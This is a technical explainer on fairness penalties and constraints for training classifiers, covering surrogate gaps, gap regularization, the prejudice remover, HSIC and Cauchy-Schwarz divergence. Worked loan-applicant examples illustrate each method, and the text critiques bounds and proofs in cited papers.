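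The linear constraint can fail when the model is flexible. Lohaus and colleagues used it to train a kernel classifier, which can draw very irregular boundaries, on 1,000 people from Adult. When they let the model be complex, tightening the constraint had no effect on the true gap. Their explanation is that a flexible model can satisfy the constraint by changing how far a few selected people are from the decision boundary, while leaving most decisions unchanged. This matters for neural networks, which are even more flexible. Bendekgey and Sudderth, in *Scalable and Stable Surrogates for Flexible Classifiers with Fairness Constraints*, prove that some earlier surrogates break down for non-convex models, including neural networks. They propose smooth upper bounds and reweighting the data instead.

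### When a small surrogate gap guarantees a small true gap

Khatti and colleagues, adapting a theorem from Yao and colleagues, state that the true gap on the training set is at most ε + γ if the surrogate gap is at most ε and every surrogate value lies within γ of 0 or 1, for some γ below one half.

The published proof contains a small error, and the stated bound is slightly too tight. For example, if γ = 0.2, the surrogate values could be 0.8, 0, 0 and 0 in one group and 0.2 for all four people in the other. Both averages are 0.2, so ε is 0 and the theorem gives a maximum true gap of 0.2. But the bank approves one person in four from the first group and nobody from the second, a gap of 0.25.

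The repair is short. Let a be the higher approval rate and b the lower. The surrogate average is at least a(1 − γ) in the first group, because each approved person counts for at least 1 − γ. In the second it is at most b + (1 − b)γ, because each refused person counts for at most γ. The surrogate gap is therefore at least (a − b)(1 − γ) − γ. Setting this to be no more than ε gives

true gap ≤ (ε + γ)/(1 − γ)

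The counterexample reaches this limit exactly. The correction makes little difference when γ is small. For example, with ε = 0.03 and γ = 0.02, the original bound is 0.050 and the corrected bound is 0.051.

Neither version applies to the linear surrogate, because its values need not be close to 0 or 1. The unscaled sigmoid is little better when its input is a score minus a threshold of 0.5. Its values then stay between 0.38 and 0.62, so γ must be at least 0.38. If the input is multiplied by α = 50, the condition holds at γ = 0.02 for everyone whose score is below 0.42 or above 0.58.

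Lohaus and colleagues object to an earlier guarantee of this kind, for linear surrogates, because developers can check its condition only after training, when they could measure the true gap directly. The same objection applies to this bound, so it is more useful for choosing a surrogate than for certifying a model.

Zhang and colleagues instead set the limits before training. They replace the step function with a convex function where the constraint caps the gap from above and a concave one where it caps the gap from below, and they derive how strict each limit must be to keep the true gap within a chosen tolerance. Lohaus and colleagues tested this method on their synthetic data, using the functions Zhang and colleagues proposed. No classifier could satisfy both limits unless the tolerance exceeded 1.13, which would allow any gap, since two rates can differ by at most 1.

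### Hard constraints against penalties

Even an accurate surrogate does not determine how strongly to enforce it. With a penalty, training may end with a gap of any size, so Khatti and colleagues use a hard constraint instead. They enforce it with sequential quadratic programming, which at each step approximates the loss by a quadratic function and the constraints by linear ones, then solves this simpler problem to find the weight update.

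They ran it on Adult using a network with two hidden layers, and on Law School using a linear model. Law School is a dataset of 20,798 law students, with race as the sensitive attribute. The constraint, a version of the 80% rule, required the lower group's approval rate to be at least a fraction δ of the higher group's.

With the unscaled sigmoid, the models reached ratios well below the requested δ. The sigmoid's narrow range would explain this. If all its values lie between 0.38 and 0.62, the ratio of two group averages is never below 0.61, so requiring a ratio of at least 0.6 excludes nothing. With α = 50, both the sigmoid and the smoothed step gave almost exactly the requested ratio.

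For comparison, the researchers trained models with a penalty equal to the square of the surrogate gap. A heavier penalty did not always produce a fairer model on Law School, and the gap did not change in proportion to the weight on either dataset. Khatti and colleagues attribute this to optimisation problems that get harder as the weight grows. Squaring the gap may also contribute, because the slope of the penalty shrinks towards zero as the model approaches parity. The comparison is not exact, because the penalty acts on the difference between approval rates and the constraint acts on their ratio.

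Khatti and colleagues conclude that constraints reduce accuracy only slightly, but their figures, measured on training data with δ = 0.8, only partly support this. They call a second fairness constraint "equal impact".

| Model | Law School | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision for everyone | 89.1% | 75.6% |
| Approval-ratio constraint | 90.1% | 81.4% |
| Equal-impact constraint | 89.9% | 84.6% |
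| Both constraints | 90.1% | 75.7% |

On Law School, the constraint had little to correct, because the ratio in the true labels is already 0.78 and a model that approves everyone comes within a point of the best result. On Adult, the model with both constraints met its fairness limits by approving almost nobody. It classifies only about 30 more people correctly, out of 26,048, than a model that refuses everyone.

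Training with constraints also takes longer when the surrogate is more accurate. Runs on the Adult dataset averaged 380 minutes on a laptop processor with the smoothed step, against 149 minutes with the covariance constraint. Khatti and colleagues argue that the time saved on tuning λ outweighs the extra training time.

Lohaus and colleagues keep the penalty but search for λ systematically. They drop the absolute value from the surrogate gap, so that raising λ moves the model from favouring one group to favouring the other. They prove that the true gap changes continuously as λ rises, so it must pass through zero, and repeatedly halving the search interval can find the λ where it does. The proof requires a strongly convex training problem, which has a single best solution, and training a neural network is not strongly convex.

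Padh and colleagues' method works with neural networks. At each step it computes separate gradients for the accuracy loss and the fairness term, then finds their shortest weighted average. Moving the network's weights a small step against that average lowers both losses. If the average is zero, no small step can lower both. Across four datasets and two fairness definitions, the method lost the least accuracy of those compared in nearly every case. But Padh and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers and took the competing methods' results from Lohaus and colleagues' paper, so the type of model may explain some of the difference.

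## How does gap regularization work?

Gap regularization uses the linear surrogate, in which each person's score stands in for the decision about them. It adds the soft gap to the accuracy loss. For demographic parity, the loss is

cross-entropy + λ × |average score in group 0 − average score in group 1|

For the eight loan applicants, the soft gap is 0.2, against a hard gap of 0.5.

For equal opportunity, the penalty compares average scores only among people with Y = 1, which gives a soft gap of 0.25 in the batch. For equalized odds, it adds the corresponding gap among people with Y = 0, for a total of 0.40. That total can reach 2, while the other two penalties cannot exceed 1, so the same λ can give the penalty more weight in an equalized odds loss.

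### Where the soft gap comes from

The relaxation goes back to Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*. They define each gap for a classifier that answers yes or no, then let the output be any number between 0 and 1 so that gradients exist. They justify this by treating the output as the probability of a yes. If the bank approved each applicant at random with a probability equal to the score, it would expect to approve 2.4 of the four people in group 0 and 1.6 of the four in group 1, so the expected gap in approval rates would be 0.2. Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2023) interpret scores the same way in *fairret*, a library of fairness penalties for PyTorch, but warn that real decisions may still depend on a hard threshold.

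Papers differ in which label their formulas use. For example, Madras and colleagues compute equal opportunity among people with Y = 0 because they treat that as the advantaged outcome.

The name "gap regularization" comes from *Fair Mixup* (Chuang and Mroueh, 2021), which used the method as a baseline. The paper's own method trains on blends of examples from the two groups. In their benchmark, Han and colleagues call the three versions of gap regularization DiffDP, DiffEopp and DiffEodd.

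Penalising a difference in averages is an older idea. *Penalizing Unfairness in Binary Classification* (Bechavod and Ligett, 2017) penalised the difference between the groups' average distances from a linear model's decision boundary, with one term for people with Y = 0 and another for people with Y = 1. Using scores between 0 and 1 instead of distances limits how much a few people far from the boundary can distort the averages.

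Other methods average the loss instead of the score. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2025) expresses equal opportunity as a limit on the difference between the groups' average losses among people with Y = 1. In the batch, that average is 0.23 in group 0 and 0.64 in group 1, a difference of 0.41. This is larger than the soft gap of 0.25 mainly because cross-entropy penalises F's low score of 0.4 heavily.

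### One training step

When group 0 has the higher average, as it does here, the gap is the average score in group 0 minus the average score in group 1. Its slope with respect to one person's score is

+1/N₀ for a member of group 0, and −1/N₁ for a member of group 1

Training moves against the slope, so it lowers every score in group 0 and raises every score in group 1. With four people in each group, the slope has a magnitude of 0.25 for everyone, whatever their score or label. In a batch with 900 people from one group and 100 from the other, it would be nine times larger for members of the smaller group than for members of the larger one.

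A network usually produces a score f by passing a raw output, called the logit, through a sigmoid. The slope of the sigmoid is f(1 − f), so the gap's slope with respect to the logit is f(1 − f)/N₀ in group 0 and −f(1 − f)/N₁ in group 1. The factor f(1 − f) is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 and only 0.09 at 0.9, so the penalty moves cases with scores near 0.5 the most. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the logit is (f − Y)/N, where N is the batch size.

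The table shows one training step with λ = 1 and a step size of 2, assuming for simplicity that training can change each applicant's logit separately. The two middle columns show how much each part of the loss changes the logit.

| Applicant | Group, label | Score | Accuracy loss | Gap penalty | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, repays | 0.90 | +0.025 | −0.045 | 0.898 |
| B | 0, repays | 0.70 | +0.075 | −0.105 | 0.694 |
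| C | 0, defaults | 0.60 | −0.150 | −0.120 | 0.534 |
| D | 0, defaults | 0.20 | −0.050 | −0.080 | 0.180 |
| E | 1, repays | 0.70 | +0.075 | +0.105 | 0.736 |
| F | 1, repays | 0.40 | +0.150 | +0.120 | 0.466 |
| G | 1, defaults | 0.30 | −0.075 | +0.105 | 0.306 |
| H | 1, defaults | 0.20 | −0.050 | +0.080 | 0.205 |

For C and F, the bank's two mistakes, both parts of the loss push the score the same way. They push in opposite directions for A and B, who would repay but whose scores fall slightly, and for G and H, who would default but whose scores rise slightly. The first step reduces the soft gap from 0.200 to 0.148, whereas the accuracy loss alone would have reduced it to 0.186. The hard gap is still 0.5 because no score has crossed the threshold. A second step moves C below 0.5 and F above it, which reduces the hard gap to zero.

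A real network scores all applicants with the same weights, so it cannot adjust each applicant's logit separately. Any change that lowers C's score also lowers the scores of people with similar features, including some who would repay, which is how the penalty reduces accuracy.

Buyl and colleagues criticise penalties of this type because the gradient moves a whole group's scores up or down, with little information about which scores to change. They compared such penalties with one that finds the closest set of fair scores, then measures how far the model's scores are from that set. This penalty adjusts each person's score differently, and it produced a clearly better trade-off on demographic parity and equal opportunity across four datasets. However, it requires solving a small optimisation problem for every batch.

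The absolute-value penalty has a minor drawback. Its slope does not shrink as the gap closes and changes sign when group 1 overtakes group 0, so training can oscillate around parity. Bechavod and Ligett also offer a squared version, which is smooth at zero, but its slope gets smaller near parity. The squared version's slope is 0.4 times the absolute version's at a gap of 0.2 and 0.04 times at a gap of 0.02.

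### Estimating the gap from a batch

Networks learn from small random samples of the data, called mini-batches, and training computes the penalty on each batch separately. A small batch gives a poor estimate of the gap between groups. Suppose a model is perfectly fair and the scores in both groups have a standard deviation of 0.25. With four people per group in each batch, the measured gap will average about 0.14 by chance alone. With 500 per group, it will average about 0.013.

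Squaring the gap does not remove the problem. On average, the squared gap in a batch equals the true squared gap plus the variance of the estimate, so a squared penalty on small batches also pushes the model to make everyone's scores more alike. In the same example, with four people per group, the variance is 0.031, close to the 0.04 that a true gap of 0.2 contributes. *Metrizing Fairness* (2022) proves that the fairness penalty it studies is biased in this way when computed from a sample, and adds correction terms for mini-batch training.

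Buyl and colleagues tested how large a batch has to be by computing one of their gap penalties for an unfair classifier on batches of different sizes. With batches of about 1,024 people or more, the average penalty closely matched the penalty on the whole test set of 39,133. At very small sizes the penalty was almost meaningless, since some batches contained nobody from one of the groups. They trained with batches of 4,096 to be safe.

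Equalized odds needs even more data, because it compares four averages, one for each combination of group and label, and some combinations can be rare. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (Mao, Deng and colleagues, 2023) tests hair-colour prediction on CelebA, a dataset of about 200,000 celebrity photographs, only 1% of which show blond men. A random batch of 128 images, the size Han and colleagues use for CelebA, would contain 1.3 blond men on average. About 28% of such batches would contain none, so the penalty would be missing one of its four averages. In many others, the average for blond men would come from a single photograph.

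Chuang and Mroueh avoid this with stratified batches, which contain a fixed number of people from each group or cell. On Adult, each batch of 1,000 contains 500 people from each group for demographic parity, or 250 from each of the four cells for equalized odds.

Fixed group proportions also ensure that a small gap in every batch means a small gap overall. Without them, suppose one batch has nine people from group 0 and one from group 1, all with scores of 0.8, and another has one from group 0 and nine from group 1, all with scores of 0.2. The gap is zero in each batch, but over both batches group 0 averages 0.74 and group 1 averages 0.26, a gap of 0.48. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) limits the gap within every batch and derives a bound on the overall gap that includes correction terms for varying group proportions. Stratified batches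 make those corrections unnecessary.

Stratification also changes how scores relate to true probabilities. If a quarter of a group has Y = 1 but the network trains on equal numbers of each label, the odds of a positive label triple, so a person whose true chance is 25% gets a score near 0.5. The shift is larger in a group with a lower base rate, so balancing the cells raises that group's scores more, even without the penalty. An experiment that adds balancing and the penalty together cannot show how much the penalty contributed.

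*Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them ALL* (Halevy, Hou and Badrinath, 2025) tested the components separately on US census data with up to 81 groups, many of them very small. Balanced batches and the fairness penalty both worsened results relative to ordinary training. Unlike the usual test, this one applied the penalty to blended examples and judged fairness by how well the scores matched true outcome rates within each group.

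### An exact solution for fixed features

Chuang and Mroueh worked out exactly what the penalty does in a simplified case. The body of the network is fixed and turns each person x into a list of features Φ(x). Only the last layer learns, and the score is a weighted sum of the features, v · Φ(x). Two directions matter:

- the label direction δ, which is the average features of people with a positive label minus those of people with a negative label
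- the group direction u, which is the average features of group 0 minus those of group 1

Because the score is a weighted sum, the soft gap is simply |v · u|. Chuang and Mroueh use a linear accuracy loss, the squared gap with weight λ₁, and a term with weight λ₂ that stops the weights v from growing without limit. The quantity to minimise is

−v · δ + (λ₁/2)(v · u)² + (λ₂/2)‖v‖²

Setting its gradient to zero gives λ₂v + λ₁(v · u)u = δ, and solving for v gives

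v = (1/λ₂) × [δ − u (u · δ)/(‖u‖² + λ₂/λ₁)]

If λ₂/λ₁ were zero, the subtraction would be a projection, removing the entire component of δ along u. Since λ₂/λ₁ is positive, some of that component remains, and Chuang and Mroueh call the operation a soft projection.

Suppose the features are income and repayment history. Both predict repayment equally well, so δ = (1, 1), but only income differs between the groups, so u = (1, 0). Without the fairness penalty and with λ₂ = 1, the weights are (1, 1) and the gap is 1. The gap can be this large because these scores are not confined to the range from 0 to 1. With λ₁ = 9, the fraction is 1/(1 + 1/9) = 0.9, so

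v = (1, 1) − 0.9 × (1, 0) = (0.1, 1)

The weight on income falls by 90%, the weight on repayment history stays the same, and the gap falls to 0.1. In this example the gap is 1/(1 + λ₁), so it never reaches zero. It would be 0.5 at λ₁ = 1 and 0.01 at λ₁ = 99. The difference in average score between people who repay and people who default, v · δ, falls from 2 to 1.1 because income helped predict repayment.

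The same formula can also give weight to an irrelevant feature. Suppose hair length, which is unrelated to repayment but differs between the groups, replaces repayment history, so that δ = (1, 0) and u = (1, 1). With λ₁ = 9 and λ₂ = 1, the weights become (0.53, −0.47). Hair length counts almost as much as income, with the opposite sign, only because it offsets the difference between the groups. Lipton and colleagues produced this behaviour in their simulated hiring data.

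### When the features also change

The solution leaves out several parts of real training, such as cross-entropy and the sigmoid, and most importantly the changes in a deep network's features. Mao and colleagues come closest to the fixed-feature case in practice. To keep large networks from overfitting the penalty, they train an image network in the ordinary way, freeze everything except the last layer, and train a new last layer with a soft equalized odds penalty on a sample with equal numbers in each cell. This gave the best fairness of the methods they compared on CelebA, though the penalty reduced accuracy somewhat. Their printed formula divides by the size of the whole group rather than the cell, which only halves the penalty on balanced data.

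Training the whole network with the penalty can make the group easier to predict from its features. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022), Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues trained image networks on CelebA with a squared soft gap penalty, using 12 values of λ for each of 72 pairs of target and sensitive attributes. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier to predict the sensitive attribute from its last layer of features. In 71 of the 72 pairs, a larger λ tended to make the sensitive attribute easier to predict, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. When the target was whether a face was labelled attractive, the accuracy of predicting sex rose by more than 8 percentage points, to 98%.

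This fits with the argument of Lipton and colleagues that a model trained for parity does best by inferring the group. A second experiment by Lohaus and his co-authors supports this reading. They trained a network with one output for the target and another for the sensitive attribute, then combined the two in a weighted sum. On some tasks, this sum closely reproduced the decisions of networks trained with the penalty. They conclude that networks trained with the penalty treat people differently by race or sex, and would probably be unlawful in many situations in the United States.

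### Strengths and weaknesses

Gap regularization adds little computation because the penalty needs only two or four averages per batch. Its gradient is added to that of the accuracy loss before backpropagation through the network. Buyl and colleagues point out that the extra computation therefore does not grow with the size of the network.

Gap regularization also has a single weight to tune, λ. Han and colleagues found that larger values generally gave smaller gaps, but on Jigsaw, a dataset of online comments, changing λ had no effect on the demographic parity gap. The penalty can also fail at large weights. In the CelebA experiments of Lohaus and his co-authors, some networks gave almost everyone the same answer. On one task, the penalty could not bring the hard gap below about 0.1. One reason may be that a squared penalty has a weak slope near parity, but they did not test this.

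Gap regularization also lets the developer choose the definition of fairness by choosing whose scores to average. This works for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds because the people in each average stay the same throughout training. Predictive parity, which compares how often approved people repay, is harder because the set of approved people changes with the model. All the methods that Buyl and colleagues tested did poorly on predictive parity, and some widened the gap.

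The penalty's main weakness is that it compares only average scores, so two groups can have equal averages and very different approval rates. *Retiring ΔDP* (2023) argues that a measure of demographic parity should be zero only when parity holds, and the soft gap does not meet that standard. A gap that is small in training may also be larger on new data.

Closing the gap for one fairness definition may also leave a gap for another, because demographic parity and equalized odds conflict when base rates differ. This applies to average scores as well as decisions, so the choice of penalty matters. Madras and colleagues found that, with adversarial training on the Adult dataset, the model trained for a particular definition was usually the most accurate at small values of that definition's gap.

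## How do independence penalties work?

Demographic parity requires the decision Ŷ to be statistically independent of the sensitive attribute S, so knowing a person's group does not help predict the decision. Any quantity that is zero under independence and grows with dependence can therefore serve as a fairness term. Gap regularization uses the difference between the two groups' average scores. Independence penalties use general measures of dependence from information theory and statistics, although two well-known versions depend on the same two averages.

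The same measures work for definitions that use the label, since equalized odds requires predictions to be independent of group among people with the same value of Y. As with gap regularization, the developer computes the penalty separately for each label and adds the results for equalized odds, or uses only the people with Y = 1 for equal opportunity.

### Mutual information

The mutual information of Ŷ and S measures how much learning one of them reduces uncertainty about the other:

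I(Ŷ; S) = Σ P(y, s) × ln [P(y, s) / (P(y) × P(s))]

The sum runs over every combination of a decision y and a group s. The fraction compares how often the combination occurs with how often it would occur if decisions and groups were independent. If they are independent, every fraction is 1, so every logarithm is 0 and the total is 0.

In the batch of eight loan applicants, the bank approves three people from group 0, which is 3/8 of the batch. If approval were independent of group, that share would be 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Summing over all four combinations of group and decision gives a mutual information of 0.131 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The maximum for two equal groups is 0.693, which the bank would reach if it approved everyone in one group and nobody in the other.

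This figure uses decisions after thresholding, so it has the same useless gradient as the hard gap.

### The prejudice remover

Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, solved this by treating each score as the probability of a positive decision. They use the word "prejudice" for a statistical dependence on S, and their penalty estimates the mutual information:

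R = Σᵢ [ f(xᵢ) × ln(q_s / q) + (1 − f(xᵢ)) × ln((1 − q_s) / (1 − q)) ]

Here q_s is the average score in person i's group and q is the average score of everyone. In the batch, q is 0.5 and the group averages are 0.6 and 0.4. Applicant A, with a score of 0.9, contributes 0.9 × ln(1.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.8) = 0.142. D, in the same group with a score of 0.2, contributes −0.142. The contributions in each group add up to 0.081, so R is 0.161, or 0.020 per person. Kamishima and colleagues leave the penalty as a sum because their accuracy loss is also a sum.

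The group averages are an approximation. An exact calculation would average the model's predictions over every possible applicant, which is impractical when there are many features. The researchers had earlier used the model's prediction for each group's average person, but found this approximation poor. The prediction for the average person can differ from the group's average prediction. With a sigmoid, for example, two applicants with logits of 2 and −4 have an average score of 0.45, but an applicant with the average logit of −1 has a score of 0.27.

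Using group averages has a consequence that the formula hides. Within a group, the logarithms are the same for everyone, so only the sum of the scores matters. The penalty therefore depends on nothing but the groups' average scores and sizes, and it is zero exactly when the soft gap is zero. When the gap is small, the penalty per person is approximately

p(1 − p) × gap² / (2q(1 − q))

where p is the share of people in group 1. For the batch this gives 0.0200, against an exact value of 0.0201.

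The prejudice remover is thus close to a squared gap penalty, and its slope also shrinks as the model approaches parity. The main difference is the factor q(1 − q), which makes the penalty for the same gap larger when positive decisions are very rare or very common. The penalty is nearly three times as large for average scores of 0.15 and 0.05 as for average scores of 0.55 and 0.45. This may suit a task such as selecting people for fraud checks, where scores of 0.15 and 0.05 mean that one group is checked three times as often as the other.

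The penalty also understates how much the thresholded decisions depend on S. It is 0.020 in the batch, while the mutual information between those decisions and S is 0.131 nats, more than six times as much.

Kamishima and colleagues tested what the penalty does to a model's features on 20,000 simulated people. Each person's first feature was a random number ε. The second was ε + 1 for people in group 1 and ε − 1 for people in group 0, and the label was positive if the two features added up to at least zero. They trained a logistic regression with separate weights for each group, so the model needs S at decision time.

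Without the penalty, the model gave both features equal weight. With a heavy penalty, the weights were 55.3 and −53.0 in group 0, and 56.1 and −54.1 in group 1. These are almost equal and opposite, so the two features largely cancel out. Including the constant terms, the logit is about 2.3ε − 0.6 in group 0 and 2.0ε − 0.5 in group 1. Both groups now cross the threshold at about ε = 0.25, whereas the labels put the cut-offs at 0.5 and −0.5. This suggests that the model used the second feature to offset the difference between the groups, much as the hair-length weight did in the soft projection example. The researchers instead concluded that the prejudice remover tends to ignore features that depend on S, because the second weight was slightly smaller in size.

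The method's inventors acknowledge two limitations. The training objective has many local minima, and the simulated results became unstable at fairness weights above 200. The penalty also needs an average score for each value of S, so it does not apply directly to a continuous attribute such as age.

### HSIC

The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion compares people in pairs instead of using group averages. *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms* (Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues, 2005) introduced it as a general test of whether two variables are related. In fairness work, it tests whether people with similar scores also tend to belong to the same group.

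The comparison uses a kernel k(a, b). The simplest is the linear kernel, a × b. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−(a − b)²/(2σ²)), is 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 as the values move apart. The width σ sets how fast it falls. With σ = 0.3, scores of 0.9 and 0.7 have a similarity of 0.80, while 0.9 and 0.2 have a similarity of 0.07.

For a batch of n people, the usual estimate is

HSIC = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

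- K is an n × n table of the similarity between every two people's scores.
- L is the same kind of table for S. With a linear kernel, an entry is 1 if both people are in group 1 and 0 otherwise.
- H is the centring matrix, which has 1 − 1/n on the diagonal and −1/n everywhere else. Multiplying L by H on both sides subtracts the averages, so that every row and column adds up to zero.
- tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. Here it amounts to multiplying each entry of K by the matching entry of HLH and adding up the products.

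In the batch, the entries of HLH are +1/4 for two people in the same group and −1/4 for two people in different groups. HSIC is therefore large when scores are more similar within groups than between them. With a Gaussian kernel of width 0.3 on the scores, the similarities add up to 22.08 for same-group pairs and 18.56 for mixed pairs. A quarter of the difference is 0.88, and dividing by 49 gives an HSIC of 0.018.

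Some authors divide by n² instead, which gives 0.0138. The choice hardly matters in a batch of 1,000, but dividing by n² makes the next step exact.

### How HSIC relates to the soft gap

HSIC simplifies when S is binary. Person i's centred group value is Sᵢ − p, which is 1 − p in group 1 and −p in group 0. The entry of HLH for two people is the product of their centred values.

| Pair | Share of all pairs | Entry of HLH |
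|---|---|---|
| Both in group 1 | p² | (1 − p)² |
| Both in group 0 | (1 − p)² | p² |
| One from each | 2p(1 − p) | −p(1 − p) |

Write k₁₁, k₀₀ and k₀₁ for the average similarity of scores within group 1, within group 0 and between the groups. Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives

HSIC = p²(1 − p)² × (k₁₁ + k₀₀ − 2k₀₁)

The part in brackets is the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). A kernel implicitly represents each score as a point in a space with many dimensions, and the MMD is the distance between the two groups' average points. In the batch, the squared MMD is 0.745 + 0.635 − 2 × 0.580 = 0.220, and a sixteenth of that is 0.0138, as before.

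The kernel on the scores determines what the MMD can detect. *Nyström M-Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion* (2023) explains that the MMD is a true distance between distributions only if the kernel is "characteristic", as the Gaussian kernel is. With such a kernel, the MMD is zero only if the two groups' scores have the same distribution, so every threshold gives equal approval rates. With a linear kernel, the average similarities are products of average scores, and the squared MMD is

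(average score in group 1 − average score in group 0)²

For the batch, HSIC with linear kernels is the squared soft gap divided by 16, or 0.04/16 = 0.0025. It is also the square of the covariance between the scores and S, which Zafar and colleagues constrained in 2017.

The early fairness papers that used HSIC chose the linear kernel for scores. Pérez-Suay, Laparra and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Kernel Learning*, added HSIC to regression models. With a linear kernel these models have an exact solution, so the developer can change the fairness weight and get the new model by solving a matrix equation. Li, Perez-Suay and colleagues (2019), in *Kernel Dependence Regularizers and Gaussian Processes with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness*, also used the linear kernel. They call the result fairness "in expectation", a weaker property than independence, because the groups' scores can have equal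 averages and different spreads. Neural networks have no exact solution, so a developer who trains one loses little by using a Gaussian kernel.

The factor p²(1 − p)² is at most 1/16, which helps explain why Han and colleagues used much larger weights for HSIC than for gap regularization. It also makes the penalty weaker when one group is small. In their version of Adult, the smaller group is about a third of the data for sex and a tenth for race. The same MMD therefore produces a penalty about six times smaller for race than for sex, and a λ that works for sex may have little effect for race.

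### Kernel width, small batches and cost

A developer who uses a Gaussian kernel has to choose its width as well as λ. The table shows the squared MMD of the eight applicants at several widths. The last column averages this value over every way of reassigning the eight people to two groups of four, which is what an unbiased bank would get by chance.

| Width σ | Squared MMD | Average with shuffled groups |
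|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.250 | 0.464 |
| 0.1 | 0.309 | 0.397 |
| 0.3 | 0.220 | 0.209 |
| 1 | 0.037 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 0.0044 | 0.0038 |

A very wide kernel behaves like a linear one. At σ = 1 and above, the squared MMD is close to the squared soft gap divided by σ², so it compares little more than the averages. With a very narrow kernel, two people count as similar only if their scores are identical. At σ = 0.01, only the matching scores of B and E and of D and H have any effect, and a small change in anyone else's score leaves the penalty unchanged. The penalty then provides almost no gradient for training, as with a sigmoid that is too steep.

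Schrab (2025) stresses in *A Practical Introduction to Kernel Discrepancies* that the width σ strongly affects these estimates. A common rule, the median heuristic, sets σ to the median distance between pairs, which is 0.3 in the batch.

The choice of kernel on S also matters. For a binary S, changing this kernel only multiplies HSIC by a constant. With a Gaussian kernel, increasing its width from 1 to 10 makes HSIC about 80 times smaller, even if the model's scores stay the same. Li and colleagues warn that tuning the kernel along with the model could therefore lower the loss without making the model any fairer. They propose a normalised penalty that does not depend on the kernel's parameters. Fixing the kernel on S in advance also avoids this problem.

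The last column of the table shows a different problem. At the median width, the real groups score 0.220 and random groups average 0.209, so almost the whole penalty is an artefact of having eight people. The bias arises because each person appears in the calculation as their own perfect match, which inflates the similarity within groups. Its size is approximately

(1/N₀ + 1/N₁) × (1 − average similarity between different people)

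With 500 people per group and the same average similarity, the bias falls to 0.0017. Dividing by (n − 1)² instead of n² does not remove it. As with a squared soft gap, the bias also pushes the network to make everyone's scores more alike. Schrab describes U-statistics, estimators that avoid the bias by leaving out self-comparisons.

Large batches reduce the bias but need more memory and computation, because the tables K and L have n² entries. A batch of 1,024 needs about a million entries in each table, and one of 4,096, the size Han and colleagues used for their largest datasets, needs nearly 17 million. A batch of all 45,222 people in Adult would need about two billion. As with the soft gap, this overhead does not grow with the size of the network, and Liu and colleagues call it modest at typical batch sizes. With linear kernels, the penalty can be computed from the averages without the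 tables.

### Penalising the scores or the features

HSIC can measure the dependence between S and many numbers at once, so a developer can also apply it inside the network. *FairSplit* (2026) computes HSIC between S and the embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network produces before its final output. If the embeddings contain no information about S, neither does any score computed from them.

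Li and colleagues show how removing the sensitive attribute S from the inputs can also remove information needed to predict the target. They simulate a target whose sign depends on whether x² is larger than z², where x is an observed feature, z is hidden, and S is proportional to x + z. The usual way to make x independent of S turns it into a multiple of x − z. But x − z alone carries no information about which square is larger, so the cleaned feature is useless for prediction, even though the target was independent of S to begin with. A penalty on the predictions leaves x intact and restricts only how the model uses it. The example is artificial, but it shows why a penalty on features can lose accuracy that a penalty on predictions would preserve.

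### The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty

Liu and colleagues propose a different way to compare the two groups' score distributions. If p(z) and q(z) are the densities of the scores in the two groups, their Cauchy-Schwarz divergence is

D = −ln [ (∫ p q)² / (∫ p² × ∫ q²) ]

The numerator measures how much the distributions overlap. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the fraction is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if the distributions are identical, so D is zero exactly when they match. The estimate uses the same three average similarities as the MMD:

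D ≈ ln k₀₀ + ln k₁₁ − 2 ln k₀₁

With a Gaussian kernel of width 0.3, it is 0.341 for the batch. The MMD is the distance between the groups' average points, and the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence depends on the angle between them.

The table shows how much the penalties differ in scale. The last column gives the weight that would make each penalty equal to the batch's cross-entropy of 0.43.

| Penalty | Value in the batch | Weight that matches the accuracy loss |
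|---|---|---|
| Soft gap | 0.200 | 2 |
| Prejudice remover, per person | 0.020 | 21 |
| HSIC, linear kernels | 0.0025 | 173 |
| HSIC, Gaussian kernel on scores | 0.0138 | 31 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz, Gaussian kernel | 0.341 | 1.3 |

In their main theoretical argument, Liu and colleagues compare their penalty, which uses the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence, with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions that is used to define mutual information. They state that for normal (Gaussian) distributions the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence is never larger than the KL divergence, and infer that it controls unfairness more tightly.

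If the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence D never exceeds the KL divergence, then a small KL guarantees a small D, but a small D does not guarantee a small KL. Dividing any penalty by 100 also gives a smaller number for the same pair of distributions, and the model would train identically after multiplying λ by 100. A useful guarantee would bound the approval gap by the size of the penalty. By Pinsker's inequality, the gap in approval rates at any threshold is at most √(KL/2), so a KL divergence of 0.02 limits the gap to 0.10. Being smaller than KL does not give D a similar bound.

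The inequality is also false as stated, because the proof uses a formula for normal distributions that is half the divergence defined above. For example, suppose one group's scores have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the other's have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The KL divergence from the first group to the second is 12.8, but the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence is 20.2. The proof does show that D is at most twice the KL divergence. Halving the penalty would make the inequality true, but it would not make the penalty more effective.

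Liu and colleagues also argue that using the angle makes the penalty less sensitive to differences in scale, such as one group's scores being more spread out, which they regard as artefacts. But a difference in the spread of scores is a real dependence on S. If two groups have the same average score, the group with more spread-out scores will receive more approvals at a high threshold.

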